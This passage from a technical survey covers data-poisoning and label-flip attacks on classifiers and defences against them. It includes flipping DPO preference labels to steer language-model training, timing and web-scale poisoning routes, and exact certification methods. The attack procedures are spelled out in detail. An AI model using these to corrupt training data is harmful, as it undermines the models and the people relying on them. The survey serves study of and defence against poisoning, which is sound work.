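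If every feature vector has length at most 1, each flip moves the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no set of K flips can succeed, based on the vectors' lengths and how closely they align. Deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard in general. One of their two attacks uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of vectors, with a penalty that discourages using any flip more than once. The other is a greedy search that repeatedly picks the vector most closely aligned with what remains of −g and subtracts it. This search ignores the sign of the alignment, so it can pick a flip that moves the gradient in the wrong direction.

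Yang and colleagues tested the attacks on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In each trial, they picked some flips at random, defined the target by their combined effect and checked whether the attacks could recover them. In a direct comparison with 50 pairs and seven planted flips, both attacks found all seven, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy search in about 0.0001 seconds. With 401 pairs and ten planted flips, the greedy search did better when the researchers selected pairs whose vectors pointed in different directions.

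These tests show that the searches can solve the selection problem when a solution exists, but not that an attacker could impose a harmful model of their choosing, because the targets were whatever models the random flips produced. In the 50-pair comparison, the flips moved the model's choice probabilities by 0.224 from those of the clean model. Yang and colleagues contrast this with a distance of only 0.012 between models trained on the recovered and the planted flips. But that distance is weak evidence of whether the attack succeeded, because in those runs it hardly changed even when the attack missed most of the planted flips.

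In this setting, as in SVM research, the attack assumes that the attacker knows the learner, including the features, and that the training objective is convex. The objective for a full language model is not convex, so the effect of a flip depends on the current weights, and a zero gradient at the target no longer guarantees that training will end there. Suya and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried their attack on a small neural network. The loss difference appeared to converge, but accuracy on the attacked class fell by less than two percentage points, even when the added samples amounted to about half of the clean data. The attack worked better when they restricted it to real digits with false labels. If a method trains a separate reward model, the attacker must also predict how errors in that model will affect the final one.

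### Trimming the most influential pairs

The fixed effect of a flip also helps the defender, because a flip reverses the direction of v but not its length. The defender can therefore calculate how much each pair could affect training without knowing which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes deleting the K pairs with the longest vectors, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Neither method tries to identify the false labels, and both lose some information from correctly labelled pairs.

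For the hard version, the flips that survive can shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K), where N is the number of pairs and δ is the length of the longest vector kept. Deleting genuine pairs adds a further error, and the bound on this error includes the sum of the K longest vectors divided by N. That term alone equals the most that K flips can shift the average gradient in ordinary DPO. The total bound is therefore always weaker than the bound with no defence, so the case for trimming has to rest on experiments.

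The main experiments used 160,000 training pairs with 48,000 flipped labels, or 30%, which Yang and colleagues describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the trained model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference:

| Attack | Training method | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Flips of the most influential pairs | Ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
| Flips of the most influential pairs | Soft trimming | 0.064 |
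| Flips of the most influential pairs | Hard trimming | 0.018 |
| Greedy search for a target | DPO with quadratic penalty | 0.1296 |
| Greedy search for a target | Soft trimming with penalty | 0.1232 |
| Greedy search for a target | Hard trimming with penalty | 0.1176 |

The defence is unusually well suited to the first attack, because the attacker flips the pairs at the top of the ranking that the defender uses for trimming. Against the targeted attack, hard trimming reduced the divergence by only 9% compared with the same penalty alone. The defender must also guess K. The guarantee fails if the guess is too low, and the defence discards more genuine data if it is too high. In tests on three preference datasets, trimming with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker had flipped 20–30% of the labels. When the attacker had flipped fewer, the defence could distort the model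 more than the attack did.

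## Where and when poisoned samples enter the training data

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can already change the training set. To build that set, somebody collects samples, a person or a program labels them, and the trainer merges them with samples from other sources. Depending on which stage an attacker controls, they may be able to choose a sample's features, its label or both.

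### From collection to the merged training set

Attackers can easily get samples into the data collected for a security classifier because its operators want data from attackers. Besides malware repositories, Biggio and colleagues mention honeypots, which are decoy systems that record whatever attackers send them. This route stays open while the classifier is in use. Shapira and Rosenberg (2020) point out in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* that a malware classifier needs a constant supply of new files from many sources to stay up to date. Their attack reduced the detection rate for malware containing a hidden trigger from 99.23% to as little as 0%, depending on the amount of poison.

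*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, considers it almost impossible for an attacker to control the labelling of malware samples, because security firms usually label them with several independent antivirus engines. In an attack the survey describes that avoids this problem, the attacker picks the harmless programs most similar to the target malware and adds sections to them, so the label "harmless" is still correct. Label flips and mislabelled digits are therefore poor models of what an attacker can do through a honeypot.

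Feedback from users gives an attacker more control over labels. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a collaborative spam filter, which learns from the messages that its users mark as spam or legitimate. An attacker with an account can mislabel the messages it receives. An attacker who also sends those messages controls both their features and their labels, as the 2012 attack that adds samples assumes. PDFRate, an online tool that checks PDF files for malware, is open to similar abuse because it asks users to confirm its verdicts on submitted files. Biggio and colleagues observe that when other people do the labelling, the poisoned message must also fool them.

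Sometimes the attacker owns the source of the training data. Xiao and colleagues mention "crowdturfing" websites, which pay workers to carry out malicious campaigns such as spamming social networks. Classifiers for detecting this activity learn from data from the sites themselves, so the sites' administrators can poison the data before anyone collects them.

Paid labellers can change labels but usually not features. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* considers labels from potentially malicious third parties, including crowd workers. Its attack corrupted 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels and made a neural network give the attacker's chosen answer to 99.4% of images containing a trigger, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.8%. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi add two routes inside the organisation that handles the data. An employee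 of a data provider may have access to the labels but not the features, and an attacker who compromises the labelling software can alter stored labels without touching the raw data.

When data sources are merged, the relevant measure is the attacker's share of the combined set. An attacker who supplies 30% of one source controls only 3% of the training data if that source contributes a tenth of the total. Merging can also remove poison by accident. For example, deleting exact duplicates would weaken attacks that rely on many copies of the same sample.

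### Why the date of arrival usually doesn't matter

An SVM trained in one batch minimises its margin term plus C times the sum of the hinge losses on the merged training set. This objective does not depend on when the samples arrived or on their order. A poisoned sample therefore has the same effect whether it arrived a year or a minute before training, provided it is in the set when training begins.

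The weight vector w is unique, so it cannot depend on the order either. The bias b occasionally has a range of equally good values, as in the earlier example where the boundary could lie anywhere between −2 and −1. Two solvers, or one solver given the samples in a different order, might then return different values of b. This difference comes from the software and gives the attacker little to exploit.

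The argument also applies to other supervised learners whenever training reaches the minimum of the loss and that minimum is unique. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) describes supervised learning in general as minimising an average loss over the training samples, and an average doesn't depend on their order either.

An attacker can plant samples long before they are needed. If the trainer keeps an archive and retrains on all of it, those samples affect each new model until somebody finds and deletes them.

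When samples are added one at a time, their order doesn't necessarily affect the final classifier. An incremental SVM, which the 2012 attack uses to save computation, updates its solution after each new sample but always reaches the exact optimum for the data so far. In the earlier example of four samples and a mislabelled copy of the one at 2, it ends at f(x) = ⅔x − ⅓ whatever the order. The intermediate classifiers do depend on the order, which matters if anybody uses them.

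Another unstated assumption is that later data do not depend on the earlier classifier. Biggio and colleagues warn that poisoning can target classifiers that retrain on data gathered during use, especially when humans provide few or none of the labels. If a classifier labels its own future training samples, poisoned samples added early can cause it to mislabel later ones. The attacker then benefits from adding them early, even though the order of samples within each training run still makes no difference.

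### Dilution, moving windows and checks

Timing also affects the attack indirectly, because it changes which samples are in the training set. If the trainer waits for more clean data before retraining, the same poisoned samples make up a smaller share of the set. Ten poisoned samples are 5% of a training set of 200 but only 1% of a set of 1,000.

The four-sample example shows how strong this effect can be. The attacker adds one sample at 4 with the label −1, and C stays at 1. The trainer then collects more genuine data, assumed for simplicity to be copies of the original four samples.

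| Genuine samples | Poisoned share | Trained SVM | Genuine samples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | f(x) = −1 | Half |
| 8 | 11% | f(x) = ⅔x − ⅓ | None |
| 12 | 8% | f(x) = x | None |

With 12 genuine samples, the attack does not change the SVM. The poisoned sample still has a hinge loss of 5, but its dual weight cannot exceed C. Each extra copy of a genuine sample can add up to C of dual weight, and three copies of each are enough to keep the boundary where it was.

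In practice, adding genuine data dilutes poison unevenly. With an RBF kernel, a falsely labelled sample mostly affects classification nearby, so new data from elsewhere do little to correct it. An attacker can also keep adding poison as the training set grows. Maintaining a 5% share as the set grows from 200 to 1,000 samples requires 50 poisoned samples in total, up from 10.

Some trainers use a moving window, which keeps only the most recent samples. With a window of 1,000 samples and 50 arrivals a day, a poisoned sample drops out after 20 days. But the window also makes the attack easier. An attacker needs only 50 samples, or two or three a day, to poison 5% of the window, compared with 1,000 to poison 5% of an archive of 20,000. A moving window therefore helps most against an attacker who has access only briefly.

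Timing also matters if somebody checks the data at one time and the trainer collects it at another. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two attacks that exploit this gap. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. In a split-view attack, the attacker takes over an expired domain on the list and replaces its content, so that users download something different from what the dataset's provider saw. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker edits a source such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot. Volunteers may soon undo the edit, but the snapshot keeps it. In both attacks, timing affects only whether the poison gets in. A review when the provider compiles the list would miss web content replaced later, whereas a filter that runs just before retraining, such as *Curie* (2016), at least examines the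 data the learner will use.

### Learners that update one sample at a time

Order matters directly when a learner takes one small step for each sample and never returns to it. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied this case for logistic regression. Their learner uses online gradient descent. When sample t arrives, it changes its weights to

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ (∇ℓ(wₜ; xₜ, yₜ) + λwₜ)

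where ℓ is the logistic loss, λ sets the strength of regularisation and ηₜ is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. Unlike the incremental SVM, this learner does not solve for the optimum after each sample, so its final weights depend on the path it took.

The attacker can change at most K of the T samples in a stream. A semi-online attacker maximises only the final classifier's error, f(w_T). This objective suits a system that is trained on a stream before it is used. A fully online attacker maximises the sum of the errors f(wₜ) over the whole stream. This objective suits a system that makes predictions while it learns, such as a tool that forecasts share prices.

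As in back-gradient optimisation, the attacker uses the chain rule to trace each sample's effect through the later steps. A poisoned sample first shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ηₜ. Each later step s then multiplies the shift by

I − ηₛ (λI + hₛ xₛxₛᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and hₛ lies between 0 and ¼. With small steps, this multiplication tends to shrink the shift. A late sample has the advantage that few steps remain to undo its effect, but if the learning rate falls over time, an early sample has the advantage of a larger first push.

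The classifier has no bias term, so flipping a label has the same effect as reversing the sign of every feature. Wang and Chaudhuri could therefore leave the labels fixed and optimise only the features, which had to stay between −1 and 1. They had the attacker fit validation samples with reversed labels, instead of maximising the loss on the true labels, to stop the search from settling on a classifier that gives every sample the same label.

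The three attacks tested differ in how they choose which positions in the stream to alter. The incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever sample has the largest gradient. The interval attack tries blocks of K consecutive samples and keeps the most harmful block. The teach-and-reinforce attack uses part of its budget on the first samples to teach the learner a wrong rule, and spreads the rest evenly over the stream to maintain it.

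The tests used streams of 400 samples from four datasets: artificial Gaussian clouds, handwritten ones and sevens, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam emails. On clean data, every learner had a test accuracy above 90%. The best positions depended on both the attacker's aim and the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Best positions for damaging the final classifier | Best positions for causing errors throughout |
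|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start, or spread out |
| Slow decay, proportional to 1/√t | End | Start, or spread out |
| Fast decay, proportional to 1/t | Start | Start |

The incremental and interval attacks selected these positions. The "spread out" entries come from the incremental attack on the two image datasets.

The chain rule helps explain the pattern. With a constant learning rate, every sample's update has the same weight, and the last samples have the fewest later steps to shrink their effect. With fast decay, the 400th step is only 1/400 the size of the first, so later samples can barely correct the shifts caused by the first ones. With slow decay, it is 1/20 the size, and the attacks still favoured the end, so the shrinking of early shifts must have outweighed their larger initial size. A fully online attacker has a further reason to start early, because an early shift affects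 every later classifier.

The incremental and interval attacks generally did the most damage to the final classifier, and teach-and-reinforce did the most damage over the whole stream. Learners with fast decay were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest this is because a few early samples largely determine the result. They recommend averaging the weights over the second half of the stream, but did not test this remedy.

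Except on the artificial data, the attacks were highly effective and beat two simpler ones. One created poisoned samples with the 2012 SVM attack and inserted them at random positions. The other flipped the labels of the first K samples, the last K or a random K, whichever worked best. Wang and Chaudhuri conclude that simple label flipping is not enough, but the version they tested chose which labels to flip only by position. A search for the most harmful flips, as ALFA does for SVMs, might have done considerably better.

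The attacker in these experiments also knows the whole stream in advance. A real attacker who wants to alter the tenth sample would have to guess the remaining 390. The results therefore show how much position can matter, but they probably overstate what an attacker could achieve in real time. The learner also sees each sample only once. If it passed through a fixed dataset many times with suitably shrinking steps, it would approach the batch solution, and the order of the samples would gradually stop mattering.

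A follow-up, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), considers a semi-online attacker who wants to steer the learner to a chosen target model. It calls a defence weak if a simple attack can reach the target quickly, and strong if no attack can reach it, however many poisoned samples it uses.

### Relabelling at every training round

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker chooses all the changes before training starts. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, who first released their work in February 2025, let the attacker choose again at every round. They study distributed training, in which several workers supply labelled examples and a server averages the resulting gradients. One malicious worker sees the current model and can flip some of its own labels before each step, but it cannot change features or add examples. The learners are logistic regression and two-layer neural networks,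 not SVMs.

Two numbers set the budget. The attacker controls a share k of the examples in each round and may flip a share b of those, so the overall share of false labels is at most

ρ = k × b

In a batch of 100, an attacker with k = 20% and b = 25% controls 20 examples and can flip the labels of five, or 5% of the batch.

The attacker would ideally choose the labels in every round to maximise the final model's error. This is intractable because it requires planning the entire training run, so El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi replace it with a goal for one round:

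minimise over the labels:  ⟨Δ, g⟩

Here g is the gradient the server computes from the poisoned batch, and Δ is a reference direction. To cause general damage, the attacker sets Δ to the gradient of the clean batch, so that the poisoned gradient points as far away from it as possible. To steer training towards a chosen model, the attacker sets Δ to the difference between the target weights and the current ones.

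With two classes labelled 0 and 1, an example contributes (p − y)x to the gradient before averaging, where p is the predicted probability of class 1. Flipping its label from 1 to 0 adds x to the gradient, and flipping it from 0 to 1 subtracts x, whatever the current weights are. The attacker therefore computes s = ⟨Δ, x⟩ for each controlled example. Flipping a 1 helps if s is negative, and flipping a 0 helps if s is positive. The attacker greedily flips the helpful examples in descending order of |s| until the budget runs out. With more than two classes, each example has a score ⟨Δ_c, x⟩ for every class c, where Δ_c is the part of Δ that belongs to that class. The attacker ranks examples by how far the highest score among the available labels exceeds the true label's score.

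Suppose the batch consists of the samples at −2, −1, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1, and that training starts with all weights at zero. The clean gradient for the weight is −¾, so a step of gradient descent correctly raises the weight. The rule first flips one of the outer samples, which changes the gradient to −¼, so the step raises the weight by only a third as much. Flipping the other outer sample changes the gradient to +¼, so the step lowers the weight.

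The rule finds the best flips for one round without searching combinations, because the flips' effects on the average gradient add up. But when an attacker relabels data for a batch SVM, each flip changes the effect of the others through retraining.

Choosing flips one round at a time is not necessarily the best rule for the whole training run, because each round's flips change the model and therefore all later gradients. In logistic regression, for example, genuine examples produce larger gradients when the model gets them wrong, so a large change in one round can lead to a stronger correction in the next. An attacker who makes smaller changes each round might do more damage by the end of training. The objective also measures only the direction of a step, not the number of errors it causes.

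El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that wider access can help an attacker more than a larger flipping budget, even when the product ρ is the same. An attacker who controls five examples in a batch of 100 and may flip all of them has only one way to make five flips, while one who controls 20 and may flip any five has 15,504. Knowing only that 5% of the labels are false is therefore not enough for a defender to judge the threat.

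An earlier version of the work reports that flipping 5% of the labels reduced test accuracy by 10–19% on ten-class problems using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. These figures are averages over six runs and the last 20 training epochs. The accuracy of the attacked models varied widely, with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, compared with about two percentage points on two-class problems.

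The earlier figures may not reflect what the correct rule achieves. The earlier pseudocode ranked examples by the score of their best label alone, without subtracting the score of the true label, so it could favour examples where a flip would gain little. The revised rule ranks examples by the gain, as the claim of optimality requires.

The 5% is also not comparable with the budgets in the SVM experiments. In the earlier version, the attacker received a new random subset of the training data in each of 200 epochs. With 5% control per epoch, the chance that the attacker never controls a given example is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. The attacker can therefore change nearly every label at some point, and an example can have a false label in one epoch and its true label in the next. An attacker who flips 5% of the labels in a stored dataset once, as in ALFA, can do much less.

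In the revised version, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also tested servers that combine gradients using a median or a trimmed mean, which limit the influence of extreme values. The attack still worked, and its effect approached that of an established attack that submits invented gradients. On normalised data, the malicious worker's gradients were on average at most 3% larger than those of honest workers, so checking gradient size alone would probably not expose the attack. The attacker must read the model and the gradients in every round. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without this access could train a substitute model on the examples it controls, but they expect this to be less effective.

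This attacker can choose labels only once if the SVM is trained in one batch. A linear SVM trained by gradient steps across several workers would be more exposed. Under the hinge loss, each flip would still change only its own example's contribution to the gradient, so the attacker could again find the best flips for one round by sorting them by gain. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi did not test this case.

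## Computing the worst possible label flips exactly

A heuristic attack such as ALFA gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do. A certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no poisoning within a given budget can change a prediction or push accuracy below a stated value. Older certificates against label flips, such as randomised smoothing, which averages over random relabellings of the training data, apply only to specially built classifiers and usually understate their robustness. An exact method finds the most harmful flips and proves that no others do more harm.

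### Replacing the learner with its optimality conditions

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, developed an exact method for SVMs with any kernel. In its basic form it handles one test sample t at a time. Write ỹ for the labels after the attack and Q for the kernel values. Their SVM has no bias b, so its score for the test sample is Σᵢ ỹᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ. If the original prediction was positive, the attacker's problem is

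minimise over ỹ:  Σᵢ ỹᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ,  where α solves the SVM's dual problem for the labels ỹ

If the lowest possible score is still positive, no permitted flips can change the prediction. If it is negative, the flips that produce it are a successful attack.

The inner problem is convex, so its solutions are exactly the points that satisfy the KKT conditions. For each training sample these are

ỹᵢ f(xᵢ) − 1 = uᵢ − vᵢ,  uᵢ αᵢ = 0,  vᵢ (C − αᵢ) = 0

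with αᵢ between 0 and C, and uᵢ and vᵢ at least 0. Here vᵢ is the sample's hinge loss, and uᵢ is the amount by which it clears its margin edge. Any numbers that meet these conditions describe a trained SVM, so a solver can search over labels and classifiers together.

Mei and Zhu also used the KKT conditions, but their attack then followed a gradient and could stop at a local optimum. Sabanayagam and colleagues instead rewrite the conditions in a form that a solver can settle completely. The obstacle is that the conditions multiply unknowns together, as in z = ỹα. Since a label has only two possible values, four linear inequalities can express this product exactly:

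−α ≤ z ≤ α,  α − C(1 − ỹ) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + ỹ) − α

The constraints force z = α when ỹ = 1 and z = −α when ỹ = −1. For conditions such as uᵢ αᵢ = 0, the method adds a binary variable that forces one of the two factors to be zero. The solver thus uses three binary variables per training sample to choose its label and its kind (reserve point, margin support vector or error support vector). The result is a mixed-integer linear program that involves no approximation.

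Solvers use branch and bound on such programs. They first let the binary variables take fractional values, which gives an easy problem and a lower bound on the score. They then fix the variables step by step and discard every branch that cannot beat the best attack found so far. A solver that runs out of time still returns the best attack it has found and a valid lower bound. The running time can grow exponentially with the number of training samples.

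For the four samples at −2, −1, 1 and 2, with C = 1 and no bias, the clean SVM is f(x) = x. One flip can reduce the score at 1 to ½ but no further, so the prediction there is safe against any single flip. Flipping both outer samples gives f(x) = −½x, which reverses every prediction. In the earlier version of this example, which included a bias, a single flip put everything in the negative class. A certificate for an SVM without a bias therefore does not apply to one with a bias.

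### Why an SVM can stand for a wide neural network

The method also applies to neural networks because of a kernel that researchers derive from the network itself, the neural tangent kernel:

k(x, x′) = average of ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

The gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and the average is over its random starting weights. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if adjusting the weights to change the output for one also changes the output for the other.

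In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the training data, so these gradients hardly change during training. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients. Training it on the hinge loss with a penalty on the last layer's weights gives the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel and no bias.

The match is exact only at infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the outputs differ by an amount of order (ln w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The theory doesn't give the constants in this bound, so it can't be used to calculate how large the difference might be for a particular network. For real networks, the certificates are therefore more useful for comparing designs than as guarantees for any one model.

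### Results with 20 labels

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network using both their links and their features. One dataset, Cora-MLb, has 1,245 nodes in two classes. Only ten nodes per class had labels for training, so a budget of 5% allows one flip.

When the attacker could choose a different flip for each test node, the most robust design had a certified accuracy of 79.1% after one flip. This is the share of test nodes that the classifier labels correctly and whose predictions no single flip can change. The figure for an ordinary network that ignored the links was 22.7%. With four flips, the method could not certify any prediction for any design.

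A real attacker has to choose one set of flips for the whole test set. The collective version of the program covers this case by adding one binary variable per test node and maximising the number of changed predictions. The table shows the share of 50 test predictions that survived the worst attack, averaged over five runs:

| Labels flipped, out of 20 | Graph network (GCN) | Graph network with linear activations (SGC) | Network without links |
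|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 45.2% | 37.6% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 42.0% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 17.2% |

More than 40% of the graph networks' predictions stayed the same after four label flips, although the attacker could have changed any one of them by targeting it alone. Certificates for single predictions can therefore greatly overstate how much one attack lowers overall accuracy.

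The damage also levels off between about three and six flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other datasets and describe the cause as unclear. A few flips may be enough to push nearly every node into one class. Nodes already in that class would keep their predictions, and changing those too would require flips that push nodes toward the other class. This would explain why the plateau lies just below one half.

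The program usually took seconds to minutes for a single test node. The collective version took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. Sabanayagam and colleagues consider it infeasible to try every set of flips when more than one or two labels can change, but 20 binary labels allow only 1,048,576 labellings. At a thousand training runs per second, checking them all would take under 18 minutes and also solve the collective problem.

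The integer program has a clearer advantage on Citeseer, which has six classes and 120 training labels. There are more than 5 × 10¹³ ways to change six of these labels, but the program took between 1 and 30 minutes. The worst single flip for each test node reduced the graph network's certified accuracy from 66% to 10.7%, and two flips reduced it to zero.

These experiments did not include ALFA or the other heuristic attacks, so they do not show how close those attacks come to the worst case. Running the attacks on the same 20 labels would be an easy way to find out.

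### When C is small, sorting is enough

The hard part of the integer program is that every flip can change all the dual weights. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, identify a case in which the weights never change. Suppose that every training sample i satisfies

C Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ| ≤ 1

No dual weight can exceed C, so the score of a training sample then always lies between −1 and 1. Every training sample therefore stays within the margin, whatever the labels, and the SVM gives it the full weight C. The prediction for a test sample t is the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ Qₜᵢ, a vote in which training samples more similar to t count for more.

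Each training sample makes a contribution to this sum, positive if it supports the current prediction and negative if it opposes it. A flip reverses the sign of the contribution, so it lowers the sum by twice the contribution's value. Suppose the contributions are 3, 3, 2, 1 and −1:

| Flips | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3, 2, 1, −1 | 8 |
| 1 | −3, 3, 2, 1, −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −3, −3, 2, 1, −1 | −4 |

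Changing the prediction takes at least two flips, so it is certified against one. Flipping the labels with the largest contributions first is optimal because no other choice of the same number of labels lowers the sum by more. To find the minimum, the attacker or defender only has to sort the contributions and count how many flips are needed.

The four-sample example meets the condition if C is at most 1/12. The contributions at 1 are then 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the minimum is again two flips.

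This simplicity limits which SVMs the method covers. Under an RBF kernel, the sum of a sample's kernel values is always greater than 1, because its similarity to itself is 1. The condition therefore always fails at C = 1, the setting used in the 2012 tests of ALFA. With a wide kernel and n samples, C may have to be as low as 1/n. Such strong regularisation can reduce accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed competitive. On MNIST, their features and kernel allowed values of C in the hundreds, so the condition hardly restricted the choice of C.

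### Certificates for 50,000 photographs

Sorting made it possible to certify classifiers for standard image datasets. Mohgaonkar and colleagues first converted the CIFAR-10 photographs into features with a network trained without labels, so that label flips could not affect the features. They then certified an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. For ten classes, the method compares the predicted class with each rival and sorts the possible gains from relabelling. Some test predictions remained certified after 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. The certificates are calculated as if the attacker could choose new flips for each test sample, so accuracy after any one attack could be considerably higher than the certified accuracy.

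For comparison, the researchers tested a method that tracks upper and lower limits on the weights through each step of training. It certified far less on the same features, because its limits widen with every step. The two classifiers were similar but not identical.

The exact counts also improve an existing defence, partition aggregation, introduced by Levine and Feizi in 2021. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote, so each flip can affect only one classifier. The original certificate assumes that one flip is always enough to change that classifier's vote, so a lead of 200 votes certifies the prediction against about 100 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate, or closely bound, how many flips each classifier can withstand, and then find the fewest flips that could overturn the majority.

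With this information, a few large parts can be better than many small ones. The experiments used kernel regression, which fits the labels by least squares, with strong regularisation. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate among correctly classified samples was 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. With weak regularisation the pattern reversed, because a few flips could change even a classifier trained on a large part.

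In several tests, a single classifier trained on all the data did better than any ensemble. On MNIST ones and sevens, its certified accuracy was still nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. Certifying an SVM ensemble on CIFAR-10 took about five seconds per image with 50 parts and just under two minutes with 500.

### Encoding the whole training run

The certificates above concern a classifier that has reached the minimum of its training objective. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, released in February 2026, covers gradient descent that stops after a set number of steps. Its mixed-integer program has variables for the labels, the weights after every step and the final test predictions. At each step, a binary variable records whether a sample has a positive hinge loss, and further constraints define the resulting update.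 Some constraints multiply two unknowns, so the program is quadratic and harder to solve than a linear one. The guarantee holds for one set of starting weights and one order of the samples.

The main label-flip test used Halfmoons, an artificial set of two crescents, with 100 training and 40 test samples. The learner was a linear SVM on nine polynomial features. Within an hour on eight processor threads, the solver proved it had found the worst attack for budgets of up to five flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For larger budgets, the solver still returned an attack and a valid upper limit on the damage, but the attack did less damage than the limit allowed. Existing methods based on looser limits certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting tested.

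Heuristic attacks are useful in this framework because a strong attack lets the solver discard more branches. The researchers added a local search that swaps a few poisoned and clean labels, retrains many models in parallel and passes any improvement to the solver. For budgets of up to about four flips, the search could try every combination and so prove optimality itself. They also tested the framework on 80 iris flowers, eight of which the attacker could replace. In that test, tightening the program's limits sped up the proof but did little to improve the attack, while a local search found strong attacks quickly. A good heuristic may therefore find the worst flips long before the solver can prove they are the worst.

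### How many flips turn one prediction?

Gupta and colleagues also use an integer program to calculate their measure of targeted robustness, the fewest label changes that let some linear classifier fit every label and give the chosen answer. A binary variable for each training label indicates whether the classifier contradicts it. Solving the program exactly is practical only for small datasets, so they calculate lower and upper bounds for larger ones.

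For the lower bound, they split the training data into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. The sum is a valid lower bound because any classifier that gives the test sample the desired label must contradict at least the minimum number of labels in every part. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test sample with the desired label, train a classifier and count the original labels it gets wrong. On average, a lower bound took under four minutes to compute and an upper bound took under two.

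They compared the upper bounds with IP-relabel, a heuristic by Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) that estimates each training sample's influence on a known model. The table gives averages for five of the 15 datasets. The last two columns show how often retraining on the altered labels gave the desired answer.

| Dataset | Training samples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Flips found by IP-relabel | Success with upper-bound flips | Success with IP-relabel |
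|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 226.5 (for 8% of targets) | 17% | 4% |
| Letters | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 168.2 (for 66%) | 55% | 34% |
| Film reviews (SST, word features) | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 67.0 (for 100%) | 99% | 61% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 42.2 (for 60%) | 93% | 46% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 7,013 (for 19%) | 33% | 7% |

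The gaps between the bounds are wide. Many lower bounds are close to zero, probably because a linear classifier with hundreds of features can fit almost any labels on a small part of the data. Smaller parts are quicker to solve but tend to give weaker lower bounds.

The upper bounds do not reliably predict how many labels an attacker must flip against a particular learner. On film reviews, IP-relabel changed an average of 67 labels and got the desired answer 61% of the time, whereas the upper bound was 1,758. A linear classifier probably cannot fit all the clean reviews, and Gupta and colleagues' count includes labels that it would get wrong without any attack. On handwritten digits, by contrast, the upper bound was only about 11 flips, but the learner usually chose a different classifier, and retraining on the altered labels gave the desired answer just 17% of the time.

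## What decides how far test accuracy falls

The same share of false labels can ruin one SVM and hardly affect another, even when nobody chooses the labels cleverly. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three kinds of classifier on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Each dataset had ten classes, 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images. They picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images uniformly at random and gave each one a random wrong label. The last three columns show how many percentage points of test accuracy each classifier lost:

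| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy, clean labels | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

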